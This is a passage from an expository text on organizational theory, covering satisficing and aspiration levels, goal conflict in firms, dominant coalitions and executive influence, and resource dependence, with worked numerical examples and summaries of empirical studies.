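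These predictions improve on an account that fits any outcome, because they could turn out to be false. But they come from a simulation that assumes power follows results. A division whose head wants what most of the others want might get its way even with a much smaller share of the profit. The model also leaves out logrolling, so its divisions cannot trade support on one choice for support on the other. Researchers have done little to find out which rule real companies follow, and Gaba and Joseph describe the empirical work on coalitions as sparse.

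## Goals as constraints with aspiration levels

The bargaining leaves a company with a list of accepted demands, such as a limit on debt, a month's stock in the warehouse and a dividend large enough to satisfy shareholders. Simon, Cyert and March thought that managers choosing between plans compare each plan with each demand separately, and accept a plan if it does well enough on all of them. The textbook firm would instead turn every item into money and pick the plan with the highest total.

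### Which requirement is the goal?

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon argued that a course of action has to satisfy a whole set of requirements to be acceptable. People often call one of these the goal and the others constraints. Simon thought this choice was largely arbitrary and that it would usually be clearer to call the whole set the goal.

He illustrated the idea with the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet, which he also discussed in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. The diet must contain minimum amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals, with calories between two limits, and the shopper wants to spend as little as possible. A shopper could instead make protein the goal and cost a constraint, and still choose the same diet. Suppose that only cost and protein matter, and that the cheapest diet with 60 grams of protein costs 4 a day. A second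 shopper who has 4 to spend and wants as much protein as possible will also get 60 grams. If 4 could buy more protein, the first shopper could have bought a little less of that better diet, still had her 60 grams and spent under 4.

The label matters more when circumstances change. If all prices halve, the first shopper buys the same diet for 2, while the second still spends 4 and gets 120 grams. Similarly, we can learn something about a company from what it does when its costs fall. It may keep the savings as profit or cut its prices to sell more.

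Simon saw another reason why one requirement can look like the goal. People use some requirements to think up options and others to test them. Suppose a company needs a new product to fill an idle factory. The sales staff start from what customers ask for, then check whether the factory could make it at a reasonable cost, while the engineers start from what the machines can make and then check whether anyone would buy it. Both groups want a product that the company can make and sell, but they will probably propose different ones because each considers only a few candidates.

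This helps explain how departments can share most of their requirements and still appear to have different goals. Simon added that a company's full set of requirements reflects what nearly every kind of participant needs to stay. The set therefore rules out plans that would break up the coalition but often leaves many others open.

### Taking the first plan that passes

Where the sales staff and the engineers start looking for a product matters because people stop looking before they have seen every option. If they could list every possible product, both groups would have the same list wherever they started, and could apply the same tests to it.

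Simon used "substantive rationality" for choosing the best action given one's goals and circumstances, and "procedural rationality" for reasoning in a sensible way. A person can have both when choosing the cheapest diet, because a computer can find the answer. Chess has too many possible games for a player to examine them all. Simon reported that expert players seldom look at as many as 100 continuations before they move. They form an idea of how good a position they can hope for and stop when they find a move that reaches it. A result that counts as satisfactory is called an aspiration level, and satisficing means taking the first option that meets every aspiration level. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces satisficing to Simon's *Administrative Behavior*.

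Cyert and March applied this idea to decisions about prices, output and sales effort. They thought five goals would be enough to describe how most manufacturers make these decisions, though a particular firm might have others. The production goal is to keep output above a minimum and fairly steady from month to month, which matters to production staff because swings mean overtime followed by layoffs. The inventory goal is to keep enough stock, which matters to warehouse managers and to salespeople whose customers want quick delivery. The sales department cares about the sales and market share goals, and top managers may prefer market share because it measures how they are doing against rivals. The profit goal matters to shareholders and to managers who want money for new projects. Each goal is a minimum or an acceptable range, so nobody has to decide how much stock is worth a point of market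 share.

Suppose a company considers only profit and market share and has three plans. Plan X would bring a profit of 12 and a market share of 20 percent, plan Y 9 and 26 percent, and plan Z 10 and 23 percent. If the aspiration levels, or floors, are 9 for profit and 20 percent for market share, all three plans pass, and the company adopts whichever one somebody proposes first. The finance director would probably propose X and the head of sales Y, and whoever went first would not need to win an argument.

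If the floors are 10 and 22, X fails on market share and Y fails on profit. The company adopts Z whatever the order, even though it is not the best plan on either goal. If the floors are 12 and 26, no plan passes, so the managers have to look for a new plan or lower a floor.

### How aspiration levels move

Cyert and March's rule for setting a new goal uses the last goal, the last result and the results of comparable firms:

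Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Eₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁,

where A is the goal, E is the company's own result, C is the result of comparable firms and t is the current period. The three weights, a₁, a₂ and a₃, add up to 1. Suppose that last year a company aimed for a profit of 10 and earned 6, while similar firms earned 8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new goal is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 5 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 8.4.

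The company has lowered its goal, but the goal is still well above what it earned. If it keeps earning 6 and the others keep earning 8, its goals in the following years will be 7.6, 7.2 and 7.0, and will approach 6.8. They will never fall to 6, because the company also compares itself with more successful firms. A company that looked only at its own past would eventually be satisfied with 6.

Goals also lag behind results. If a company sets each goal at the average of its last goal and its last result, and its profit rises by 1 every year, profit will settle at 2 above the goal. If profit falls by 1 every year, it will settle at 2 below. This lag produces organizational slack in good years, and in bad years managers keep missing goals they have already lowered.

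Simon had pointed out in the 1950s that aspiration levels tend to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and to fall when they don't. This makes it more likely that at least one option, but not many, will pass. It also means that a company can change its mind about a plan even when the plan is the same. After two good years, for example, the floors of 9 and 20 might rise to 10 and 22, and a company that had adopted X would replace it with Z.

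### When floors amount to maximizing

A company with floors is sometimes still maximizing something. If it sets a floor of 20 for market share and then looks for the most profit, it is solving the same kind of problem as the shopper looking for the cheapest diet, and it will choose X. It will also choose X if it keeps raising its floor for profit until only one plan is left. So if searching is easy and managers raise a floor every time they reach it, satisficing can turn into maximizing. And if a larger market share always meant a larger profit, ranking plans by either would give the same order, so the company would need only one of the two goals.

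The choice of Z is harder to reproduce. Suppose the company decides that a point of market share is always worth w units of profit, and picks the plan with the highest value of

profit + w × market share.

X beats Z if w is less than two-thirds, and Y beats Z if w is more than one-third. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so Z never wins, though floors of 10 and 22 always select it. A more complicated scale could put Z first, for example by heavily penalizing a plan that is weak on either goal.

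We can also describe any satisficing company as choosing the plan with the highest score on a scale that gives a plan 1 if it meets every floor and 0 if it doesn't. But this explains very little. If X and Y both get 1, the company's choice depends on which one somebody proposed first, and the scale leaves that out. The scale also gives X the same score as a plan with a profit of 13 and a market share of 21 percent, which is better on both goals. A company that found X first would miss the better plan. We would also have to redraw the scale whenever the floors moved.

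Some economists would say that the company may do best to stop searching early, even if it misses a better plan, because looking further takes time and money. They may be right, but to work out the best moment to stop, the managers would need to know how good the undiscovered plans are likely to be and what it would cost to find them. Estimating these can easily be harder than choosing a plan.

### Profit, size and safety

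If companies watch several goals, each with its own minimum acceptable level, they should change their behavior when a result falls below its minimum, and one goal should affect how they respond to another. Researchers have looked for both effects.

The organization theorist Henrich Greve did much of this work. Drawing partly on his data on Japanese shipbuilders, Greve (2003) found that companies soon make fewer changes when results are good but are slow to make more when results are poor. Aspiration levels therefore seem to matter, but a company below its floor does not start searching as quickly as Cyert and March's account would suggest.

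In a 2008 study of insurance companies in Norway, Greve treated size as a goal with its own aspiration level. Companies that were smaller than they aspired to be tended to grow faster, particularly when their profitability was already satisfactory. This fits Cyert and March's idea that companies attend to goals in sequence, in this case profit first and then size.

Vibha Gaba and Greve studied airlines around the world, using records of their fleets and of accidents in which an aircraft was damaged beyond repair. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, less profitable airlines responded more strongly to these accidents by selling aircraft, even though replacing aircraft costs money and a struggling company might put off spending on safety until its profits recovered. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low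 profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55 percent after such an accident, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable were 50 percent more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve argue that when a company is in trouble on several goals, it gives priority to the one that matters most for its survival. A scandal that a profitable airline can survive may destroy a weak one. The insurance companies fit this explanation, since a small insurer can do well without growing but not if it keeps losing money. We therefore can't assume that profit always comes first, and to predict which goal a company will attend to, we have to know what its managers think could destroy it.

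Another possible explanation is that an accident drives away passengers, and a weak airline then sells aircraft because it has too many seats or needs cash. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* criticizes research on aspiration levels in general on these grounds, arguing that "the vast majority of confirmations fail to consider alternative explanations". The criticism has some force here, but Gaba and Greve also found that unprofitable airlines were more inclined to sell aircraft when news coverage of their fleet was least favorable, which is easier to explain if the airlines were worried about their reputation for safety.

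Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), an airline's accident risk was highest when its results were near its financial target and fell as they moved further above or below it. Because accidents are rare, Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 lesser incidents, and BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that the pattern held.

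A possible explanation is that a small saving matters most near the profit target. An airline slightly below its target can reach it by spending a little less on maintenance or training, and one slightly above can use the same saving to stay there. An airline far below would still miss its target, and one far above has no need to economize. If this is right, a floor for profit does most harm to other goals when managers are close to it. Madsen's finding is in tension with other research, though. Gaba and Greve say there is good evidence that airlines' safety records get worse when profits are low. They suggest that senior managers may sell suspect aircraft partly to offset the risks that cost-cutting creates elsewhere in the company.

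### Jensen's case for a single objective

The best-known attack on running a company with several goals came from the Harvard financial economist Michael Jensen. His 2001 article *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* argues that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension" unless the dimensions always rise and fall together. A manager told to maximize profit, market share and growth has no reasoned way to decide when they conflict. Jensen expected this to cause confusion and put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. He also thought managers with many objectives could justify almost anything they did, so nobody could hold them to account.

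Jensen wanted companies to maximize their total long-run market value. When the interests of employees and customers conflict, he thought managers should make the trade-off that adds most to that value. He did not want managers to neglect either group, because a company that treats its employees or customers badly will lose value.

Jensen is right that a manager told to maximize both profit and market share cannot choose between X and Y, but Cyert and March's companies are not maximizing. A manager with floors of 10 and 22 can choose Z. Jensen's argument is much stronger when several plans meet both floors or none does, because the floors then give no guidance and the decision may depend on who spoke first. Justifying floors of 10 and 22 rather than 12 and 20 would also require considering how much profit a point of market share is worth, which is the comparison Jensen thought managers should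 make openly.

One reply is that value is often too distant from daily work to guide it. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, give the example of a salesperson deciding whether to call a possible customer. Even if everybody agrees with Jensen that the company should maximize its value, she can't work out what one call would add to future cash flow. Her company therefore gives her targets for things like new leads and repeat business, and these targets may conflict. Financial measures don't necessarily move together either. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite studies in which measures such as return on assets and total return to stockholders had correlations between −0.14 and −0.23, so a company that improved on one tended to do slightly worse on another. Jensen accepted part of this. He described value as the way to keep score, and said that people need more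 than a score to know how to create value.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also built a simulation to test whether having several goals paralyzes a company. Their company makes 24 decisions, each with two possible settings, and every decision affects every goal. In each period, managers try changing one decision and keep the change if it improves at least one goal and makes none worse. The company starts with an average performance of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 250 periods, performance had risen to about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two, but had not improved with eight.

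We can reproduce these figures for the simplest version, in which no decision affects the results of another. Each setting of a decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, and two such amounts differ by one-third on average. With one goal, changing a decision is an improvement half the time, so the company should end up at

0.5 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

With two goals, a change improves both only a quarter of the time, which gives 0.5 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.58. With eight goals, a change improves all of them only one time in 256, and the company has just 24 decisions to try.

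The simulation's apparent support for Jensen depends on how its managers treat their goals. They reject any change that lowers performance on any goal, so every floor is at the current level. Cyert and March's companies usually have some slack. If a company has adopted Z and its floors are 10 and 23, it can't move to X or Y, but if its floors are 9 and 20, it can move to either. The simulation therefore shows that having several goals can paralyze a company with no slack, which is a narrower claim than Jensen's.

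Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three remedies. They gave the whole company one of its goals and ignored the rest, gave different goals to different departments, or had the company pursue one goal at a time and change it periodically. In their model, all three improved the company's average performance across all its goals, including the ones managers were ignoring, compared with pursuing every goal at once. With eight goals, managers who considered two, three or four of them did no better than managers who considered one. These results support Jensen's view that managers need a clear focus, but not his view that they all need the same one.

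Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?*, tested the argument using data on French manufacturers' objectives and results. For most objectives, though not all, a company tended to do better on a measure if it had made that measure an objective, and worse the more other objectives it had. The companies chose their own objectives, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that chooses many. Still, the study is direct evidence for Jensen's view that each additional goal reduces performance on the others.

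They also found a benefit that he did not predict, which is that a company's results on two goals moved together more closely when it pursued both. Sengul suggests in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that managers who have to watch both efficiency and quality may discover changes that improve both, such as a better production process. The drawbacks of having several goals were smaller in companies where people often coordinated face to face or where pay depended on performance, and larger in companies that relied on information technology to coordinate.

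The evidence is therefore good that adding goals does harm, as Jensen argues, but weaker that a company should have only one. A company can also concentrate on one goal without permanently giving up the others. Ethiraj and Levinthal describe how Komatsu, the Japanese earth-moving equipment maker, concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on cutting costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad. It returned to cutting costs in the late 1970s and began to extend its product range in the early 1980s. The simulation suggests that with each change of goal, Komatsu would have lost some of its gains on the previous one. Someone also has to decide when to change goals and which to pursue next, and at Komatsu that was the chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai.

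## Top executives and the dominant coalition

Ryoichi Kawai could move all of Komatsu from quality to cost-cutting, which none of the workers, lenders and dealers in its coalition could have done. Organization theorists call the members with enough power to set a firm's goals at a given time the dominant coalition. The idea goes back to Cyert and March, and the sociologist James Thompson developed it in *Organizations in Action* (1967).

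Thompson defined an organization's goals as what its dominant coalition intends for the organization's future, such as which products it will make and whom it will serve. This let him discuss goals without claiming that the organization itself wants anything or listing every member's wishes. He expected the dominant coalition to grow as a firm faces more kinds of uncertainty, because more people then have skills the others depend on. If the coalition grows large, a smaller inner circle has to conduct its business. Thompson thought that an organization with widely scattered power would be paralyzed without such a circle.

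Legal control rights affect who belongs to the dominant coalition but don't fully determine it. A family may own most of a company but leave policy to the managers, while a bank that owns no shares may dictate policy to a company that can't repay its loans.

### How departments become powerful

In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues tried to explain why some departments have more power than others at the same level of the organization chart. In their "strategic contingencies" theory, a department gains power when it deals with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other departments, when nobody else can easily do its work, and when a halt in its work would soon affect the rest of the firm.

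A department that faces uncertainty gains power only if it can do something about it. If a sales department persuades customers to order six months ahead, for example, the factory can plan its work, and the head of production has a reason to keep the head of sales happy. A sales department that passes every swing in orders on to the factory makes the factory's work harder and gains no power by doing so.

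The French sociologist Michel Crozier described an extreme case in state-owned tobacco factories. Management had made almost everything predictable except machine breakdowns, which only the maintenance workers could repair. These workers ranked below the supervisors, but they had great influence on the shop floor and protected it by keeping repair instructions to themselves. More reliable machines would have reduced their influence even if their jobs and the formal rules had stayed the same.

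This theory can become as circular as the account of inducements. If we call a problem critical because the department that handles it is powerful, we haven't explained the department's power, so a researcher has to measure a department's importance separately from its power. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik did this in a 1974 study of a university. As Levinthal and Pham report, they found that the best predictor of an academic department's power was its share of the outside grants and contracts.

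### What executives notice

Knowing which people are powerful is not enough to predict what they will do. In a 1984 article, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that organizations reflect their top managers, a view now known as upper echelons theory. They started from Simon's point that nobody can take in everything. Managers attend to only some of what is happening, notice only part of that, and interpret what they notice in light of what they already believe. Their experience affects each step, so two capable executives can see different problems in the same company.

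Executives seldom let researchers test their beliefs, so Hambrick and Mason proposed using facts that are easier to find, such as age, education and career. They predicted, for example, that companies with younger managers would take more risks, and that managers who had risen through sales or product development would emphasize new products more than those from production or accounting.

Simon and Dewitt Dearborn had already tested part of this idea in 1958, when they asked 23 executives from one company to read a long description of a steel firm and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. The sample was tiny, but the executives had all read the same description, and nobody had asked them to speak for their departments.

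Executives' experience outside the company may matter too. Schoar and Zuo (2016), in *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?*, build on their earlier finding that chief executives who began their careers in a recession manage more conservatively. A company's present needs can't have caused a recession decades ago, though a board that wants caution may still look for a cautious person.

### Managers who change companies

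If a company borrows heavily under one chief executive, the executive may like debt, or the company may always borrow heavily. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, separated these explanations by following managers who moved between companies. Their data covered about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999 and slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies.

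They first predicted each company's policies from its usual behavior, the year, and circumstances such as its size and earnings. They then added a separate term for each manager to see how much the predictions improved. The share of variation they could explain rose from 25 to 36 percent for the number of acquisitions, from 65 to 72 percent for dividends, and from 72 to 77 percent for return on assets, which is profit relative to what the company owns. A manager a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking was associated with a return on assets about 3 percentage points higher than predicted, and one a quarter of the way from the bottom with a return about 3 points lower.

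Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether managers behaved similarly in both jobs. If a manager's first company had held 1 point more cash than predicted, the second held 0.74 points more on average. When they repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the figure fell to 0.05, so the change came after the manager arrived.

They did not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers, because companies don't hire executives at random. A board that has decided to buy up competitors will look for someone who has done it before. The acquisitions will begin when the new executive arrives, but the directors will already have chosen the policy.

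Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, addressed this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. If executives impose their own styles, policy should change unusually sharply when one replaces another, but it did not after these departures. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), used data on 8,615 companies and departures caused by death, illness and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. It reported no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability. Policy did change sharply after other departures, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues think the new executives do have an effect in these cases, but that the board anticipates it when it appoints them.

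Bertrand and Schoar's statistical method can also mistake a company's trend for a manager's influence. If a company's debt rises steadily from 20 to 40 percent of its assets over twenty years, for reasons unrelated to its managers, debt in the last five years will be about 7.5 points above the company's average. The method would attribute that difference to a preference for borrowing in any manager who worked there only during those five years. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the 2003 results and generally got weaker ones. When they randomly shuffled the managers' periods of employment, the results were generally as strong as with the real data.

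Chance trends are a less likely explanation for the similarity between a manager's two jobs, since trends at one company should not match those at another. But in *Managers with and without Style*, Fee and colleagues conclude that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next. The evidence that executives impose their personal habits on companies is therefore weak. There is better evidence that boards choose executives to carry out a change. This fits the idea of a dominant coalition quite well, because the directors and the executive they choose may set the goals together.

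### Business graduates and wages

Some kinds of executive do seem to affect what other members of the coalition receive. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied 1,300 listed companies in the United States and 2,366 firms in Denmark that had appointed their first chief executive with a business degree. They compared these with companies that had never had one, allowing for differences in industry, region and size.

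Before the appointments, wages in the two groups had moved in parallel. Five years afterwards, workers at the American companies with business-trained chief executives earned 6 percent less than they otherwise would have, and workers at the Danish ones earned 3 percent less. The labor share, the part of value added that goes to workers, was 5 percentage points lower in the United States and 3 points lower in Denmark. Most of these companies raised pay more slowly rather than cutting it in cash terms.

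The companies did not sell more, invest more or hire more people as a result. Return on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. In the United States, annual payments to shareholders rose by 1.6 percent of assets. In Denmark, dividends rose by a similar amount within three years and then fell back. Business-trained chief executives also earned 2.5 percent more than comparable executives in the United States and 9.7 percent more in Denmark.

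In the earlier example, a company took in 100 and its workers would stay for 50. If its managers had been paying them 55 and a new chief executive lets pay fall 6 percent behind, to 51.7, the owners get another 3.3 as long as the company still takes in 100. The average worker still receives more than the minimum and has no reason to leave, but minimums differ, so some workers will go. After the American appointments, the share of workers leaving rose by 4.4 percentage points. The best-paid workers were the most likely to leave, even though their pay suffered less than that of low-wage workers, probably because they had better offers elsewhere.

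A board may appoint a business graduate because it already wants to hold down wages. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at appointments that followed a chief executive's retirement or death. In Denmark, the results for these 276 retirements and 14 deaths were much the same as for all appointments.

The board still chooses the successor, so they also used the makeup of American boards. A board with more outside directors who had business degrees was much more likely to appoint a business graduate when the old chief executive retired. Wages at these companies followed the same path as elsewhere until then, and fell behind afterwards. The similar path beforehand makes it less likely that such boards had been pressing for lower wages all along. If the directors did appoint business graduates to lower wages, the coalition still changed its terms when its leadership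 changed, but the directors would be more responsible for the change.

The American result for the labor share is the least secure, because Acemoglu and colleagues cannot rule out that it continued an existing decline. The result for wages is stronger, and their evidence from Danish exports helps explain it. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 percent for a 10 percent rise in value added per worker, while business-trained managers raised them by practically nothing. Neither kind of manager cut wages when exports fell. The difference between them thus concerns how to divide a surplus rather than how to create one.

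These findings also support Hambrick and Mason's view that education affects what executives choose. In Denmark, managers with economics or engineering degrees did not have the same effect. Managers who got their business degrees after 1980, when business schools were putting more emphasis on shareholder value, had a larger effect on earnings (3.6 percent) than those who got them earlier (1.1 percent). But people who care less about sharing profits with workers may be more inclined to study business. In a 2022 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to argue that the education itself was responsible. The 2025 version leaves the question to a separate paper.

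The results may be consistent with those of Fee and colleagues, who found no unusual changes when a chief executive died or fell ill. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no change in most of the policies that Fee and colleagues examined, including investment and growth. The studies also asked different questions. Fee and colleagues looked for unusual changes after departures in general, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the effect of replacing one kind of executive with another. When one executive without a business degree replaced another, wages did not change.

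### Keeping power and losing it

When Danish companies replaced a business-trained chief executive with one without business training, neither wages nor the labor share recovered. In the United States, the labor share rose after such a change but workers' earnings did not, and the companies' annual filings continued to emphasize shareholder value and cost-cutting. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this is partly because companies making the change were often in decline. They also think a business-trained manager may do lasting damage to relations with workers.

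A dominant coalition can also deliberately protect itself. In 1978 Pfeffer and Salancik pointed out that people in power can limit their rivals by writing the rules, assigning the jobs and deciding who gets what information. They suggested measuring how firmly a group is entrenched by how serious a problem has to become before the organization responds. But they did not think any group could survive repeated failure indefinitely. William Ocasio, who studied chief executives' departures from American industrial companies between 1960 and 1990, called the movement of power from one group to another "circulation" and thought hard times gave challengers their best chance.

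Levinthal and Pham's simulation shows how entrenchment and circulation can come from the same process. It compares a company whose divisions vote, with weights set by their results, to one run by a single well-meaning leader. Each company has three divisions, and each division has seven either-or choices of its own. In every period, each division tries changing one choice and keeps the change if its results improve. The divisions or the leader then reconsider either the companywide policy or the measure used to judge the divisions.

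A number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how sharply the divisions' interests conflict over the yardstick. The model draws the payoff from each choice at random, between δ/2 and 1 if the yardstick suits the division and between 0 and 1 − δ/2 if it doesn't. The averages are therefore

1/2 + δ/4 and 1/2 − δ/4,

which differ by δ/2. At δ = 0 the yardstick makes no systematic difference. At δ = 1 the average payoff is 0.75 with a favorable yardstick and 0.25 with an unfavorable one, and even the worst favorable result is at least as good as the best unfavorable one.

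Levinthal and Pham first let the company settle down, which took about 20 periods, while its three markets stayed the same size. The company did better under the leader than under politics, and the gap widened as conflict increased. Under politics, when δ was above 0.5, a randomly chosen yardstick became permanent about 85 percent of the time, because the divisions it favored had the most votes. The leader found the best yardstick in almost all of these runs, but chose the best companywide policy less than 70 percent of the time, because the divisions had fitted their own choices to whichever policy they started with.

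A dominant coalition can also grow because its opponents adapt. When conflict was low, the average number of divisions that preferred the current yardstick rose from 1.83 to 2.8 out of three. The new supporters switched without being persuaded or paid, because they had arranged their work around the yardstick and changing it would now have hurt them.

Next, Levinthal and Pham randomly chose one of the three markets to grow. Each market started at a size of 1, and the chosen one gained 0.1 in every period. After 200 periods it had reached 21, more than 90 percent of the total. When the existing strategy did not suit the growing division, the company needed to change strategy.

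An invented example shows why politics may change a firm's strategy sooner than a leader would. Suppose the current strategy gives the two older divisions a result of 0.8 per unit of market and the growing division 0.5. The older divisions' markets total 2 units, so the growing division has more than half of the votes once its own market passes 3.2 units, because 0.5 × 3.2 equals 0.8 × 2. That happens after 22 periods, when it serves about 62 percent of the total market. A leader instead compares immediate gains and losses. Suppose a new strategy would at first raise the growing division's result by only 0.1 per unit, because its own choices still fit the old strategy, and lower the others' by 0.3. The leader will not change strategy until the growing market passes 6 units, which takes 50 periods. By then the growing division serves 75 percent of the total market.

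The simulation gave similar figures. For δ below 0.4, the leader waited to change until the divisions that wanted a change served more than 75 percent of the market, while a political company changed at around 60 to 65 percent. Both were late, since the ideal point was 50 percent. For δ between 0 and 0.3, the political company made its first change roughly 35 to 48 periods earlier than the leader and performed better on average over the 200 periods.

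When δ rose above 0.5, the leader did better. If the strategy instead gives the older divisions 0.9 and the growing division only 0.2 (again invented figures), the growing division now needs a market of 9, about 82 percent of the total, to outvote the others. But the leader can see more easily that the strategy is wrong, because changing it would immediately help the growing division a great deal. Sharp conflict therefore makes the right choice clearer to someone who cares about the total, but it also gives more power to the people who benefit from the wrong choice.

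Levinthal and Pham also ran the model with divisions that could not adapt. The leader then usually changed strategy at the right time, and politics did worse than the leader at every level of conflict. Politics is therefore useful only where people have become used to a strategy and can no longer see its drawbacks. In a changing market, giving every division an equal vote performed much worse than both the leader and weighted votes, because two small divisions could outvote one that served most of the customers.

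In the simulation, the market grew gradually but the company's strategy changed abruptly, because a division may get nothing with 49 percent of the votes and get its way with 51 percent. An outsider could mistake such a change for a response to a sudden event. Real companies may change even later than the political company in the model, where dominant divisions could keep power only through their results and not by rewriting the voting rules, hiding information or choosing the next chief executive.

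## Outside groups that control resources the firm needs

The people who run a firm can rewrite its internal rules, but they still depend on outsiders. A bank can refuse to renew a loan, and a large customer can take its orders elsewhere. Cyert and March counted such groups as members of the coalition, but said little about which of them a firm will listen to. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik addressed this with resource dependence theory, which holds that a firm yields to an outsider's demands to the degree that it depends on something the outsider controls.

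### How dependence gives an outsider power

The idea came from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, whether the parties are individuals or groups. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a firm depends more on an outsider when the resource is more important to the firm, when the outsider has more discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and when fewer others supply it.

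Suppose the company that receives 100 and needs 85 to keep its workers, suppliers and lenders gets 40 of the 100 from one customer, who demands a change in the product. If the customer left, the company would save 20 in costs but lose 40 in revenue. It would then take in 60 and need 65, so the coalition could not hold together. If the company could sell three-quarters of those goods to somebody else, it would take in 90 and need 80, and would be only 5 worse off. The customer accounts for 40 percent of sales in both cases. In the first, the managers should accept almost any change that costs less than the 20 the company would lose if the customer left. In the second, they should refuse any change that costs more than 5.

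Managers have more reason to take a threat to withhold a resource seriously when the group making it has discretion over that resource. A customer whose contract runs for another five years can complain but can't leave. A government office that must give a permit to anyone who meets published conditions has less power over a firm than one that can refuse for its own reasons.

Pfeffer and Salancik added other conditions. The firm must know what the outsider wants and be able to do it, and the outsider must be able to see whether the firm has complied. The firm is less likely to yield if it controls something the outsider needs, or if the demand conflicts with those of other groups it depends on. A customer who wants lower prices and a union that wants higher wages can each get less than they would without the other's demand, even if both have strong positions.

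### Defense contractors and disk drives

In one of two cases about governments in the 1978 book, managers in Israel said how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. Those whose firms depended more on the government said they would give up more. Their answers may not match what they would actually do.

The other case concerned American defense contractors, and Salancik published a fuller study of it in 1979. He wrote to large contractors asking about their efforts to employ women, then compared their responses with how much they relied on government business. The more dependent firms tended to be more responsive. Federal rules already required all government contractors to take affirmative action for women, so the rules alone could not explain why some responded better than others, but the size of the government's orders may explain it. However,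 a company could easily write a good reply without hiring any more women.

In their 1996 study of computer disk-drive makers, Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower describe customers who influenced companies without threatening them. The leading makers were good at improving the drives their customers already bought, even when this required difficult new technology. They did much worse with smaller drives that their main customers didn't want. In the late 1970s the makers of 14-inch drives sold mostly to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted 300 to 400 megabytes per drive. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes. Minicomputer makers bought them from new companies, and most of the 14-inch makers never produced an 8-inch drive.

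Seagate's engineers built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in 1985, before most of its rivals had one. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more capacity. The staff then lowered its sales forecasts for the drive, and senior managers dropped the project. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers, and Seagate did not ship its own until 1988.

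Levinthal and Pham report that Christensen and Bower linked the needs of a firm's most powerful customers to the kinds of proposals that get support inside the firm. The link arises because middle managers can back only a few projects and prefer those with known buyers. Seagate's customers did not ask it to cancel anything, and probably didn't care whether it did.

An economist might say that Seagate was only trying to make money, since its desktop customers were its best source of profit. The study can't easily rule this out, because a firm that yields to important customers will often act the same way as one that pursues profit with poor forecasts. The damage to Seagate is also easy to overstate, since it recovered and bought Conner in 1996.

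### How firms reduce their dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik also expected managers to try to escape outsiders' control. A firm can buy a supplier, or diversify so that no single customer matters as much. If a merger is too expensive or illegal, the firm can form an alliance or a joint venture. It can give a banker a seat on the board, hoping for advice and easier credit, though the banker will then have a say in its policies. It can lobby for a tariff or a favorable regulation, or join a trade association that lobbies for the whole industry.

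A firm may also respond by replacing its chief executive. If a hospital comes to depend on insurers instead of donors, its board may want someone who understands insurance. This fits the evidence that boards choose new executives to carry out changes the directors already want. Outsiders may therefore influence who joins the dominant coalition without voting on it.

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, found a problem in the account of mergers. Pfeffer and Salancik thought a firm would try to absorb a partner on which it depended, but said less about why the partner would agree. Casciaro and Piskorski separated two quantities. If D_A is firm A's dependence on B, and D_B is B's dependence on A, then

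power imbalance = |D_A − D_B|,

mutual dependence = D_A + D_B.

Suppose A would lose 20 and B would lose 5 if their relationship ended. The imbalance is the difference, 15, and the mutual dependence is the sum, 25. If each would lose 20, the imbalance is zero but the mutual dependence is 40. A is equally dependent on B in both cases, so a theory based only on A's dependence would predict the same behavior in both.

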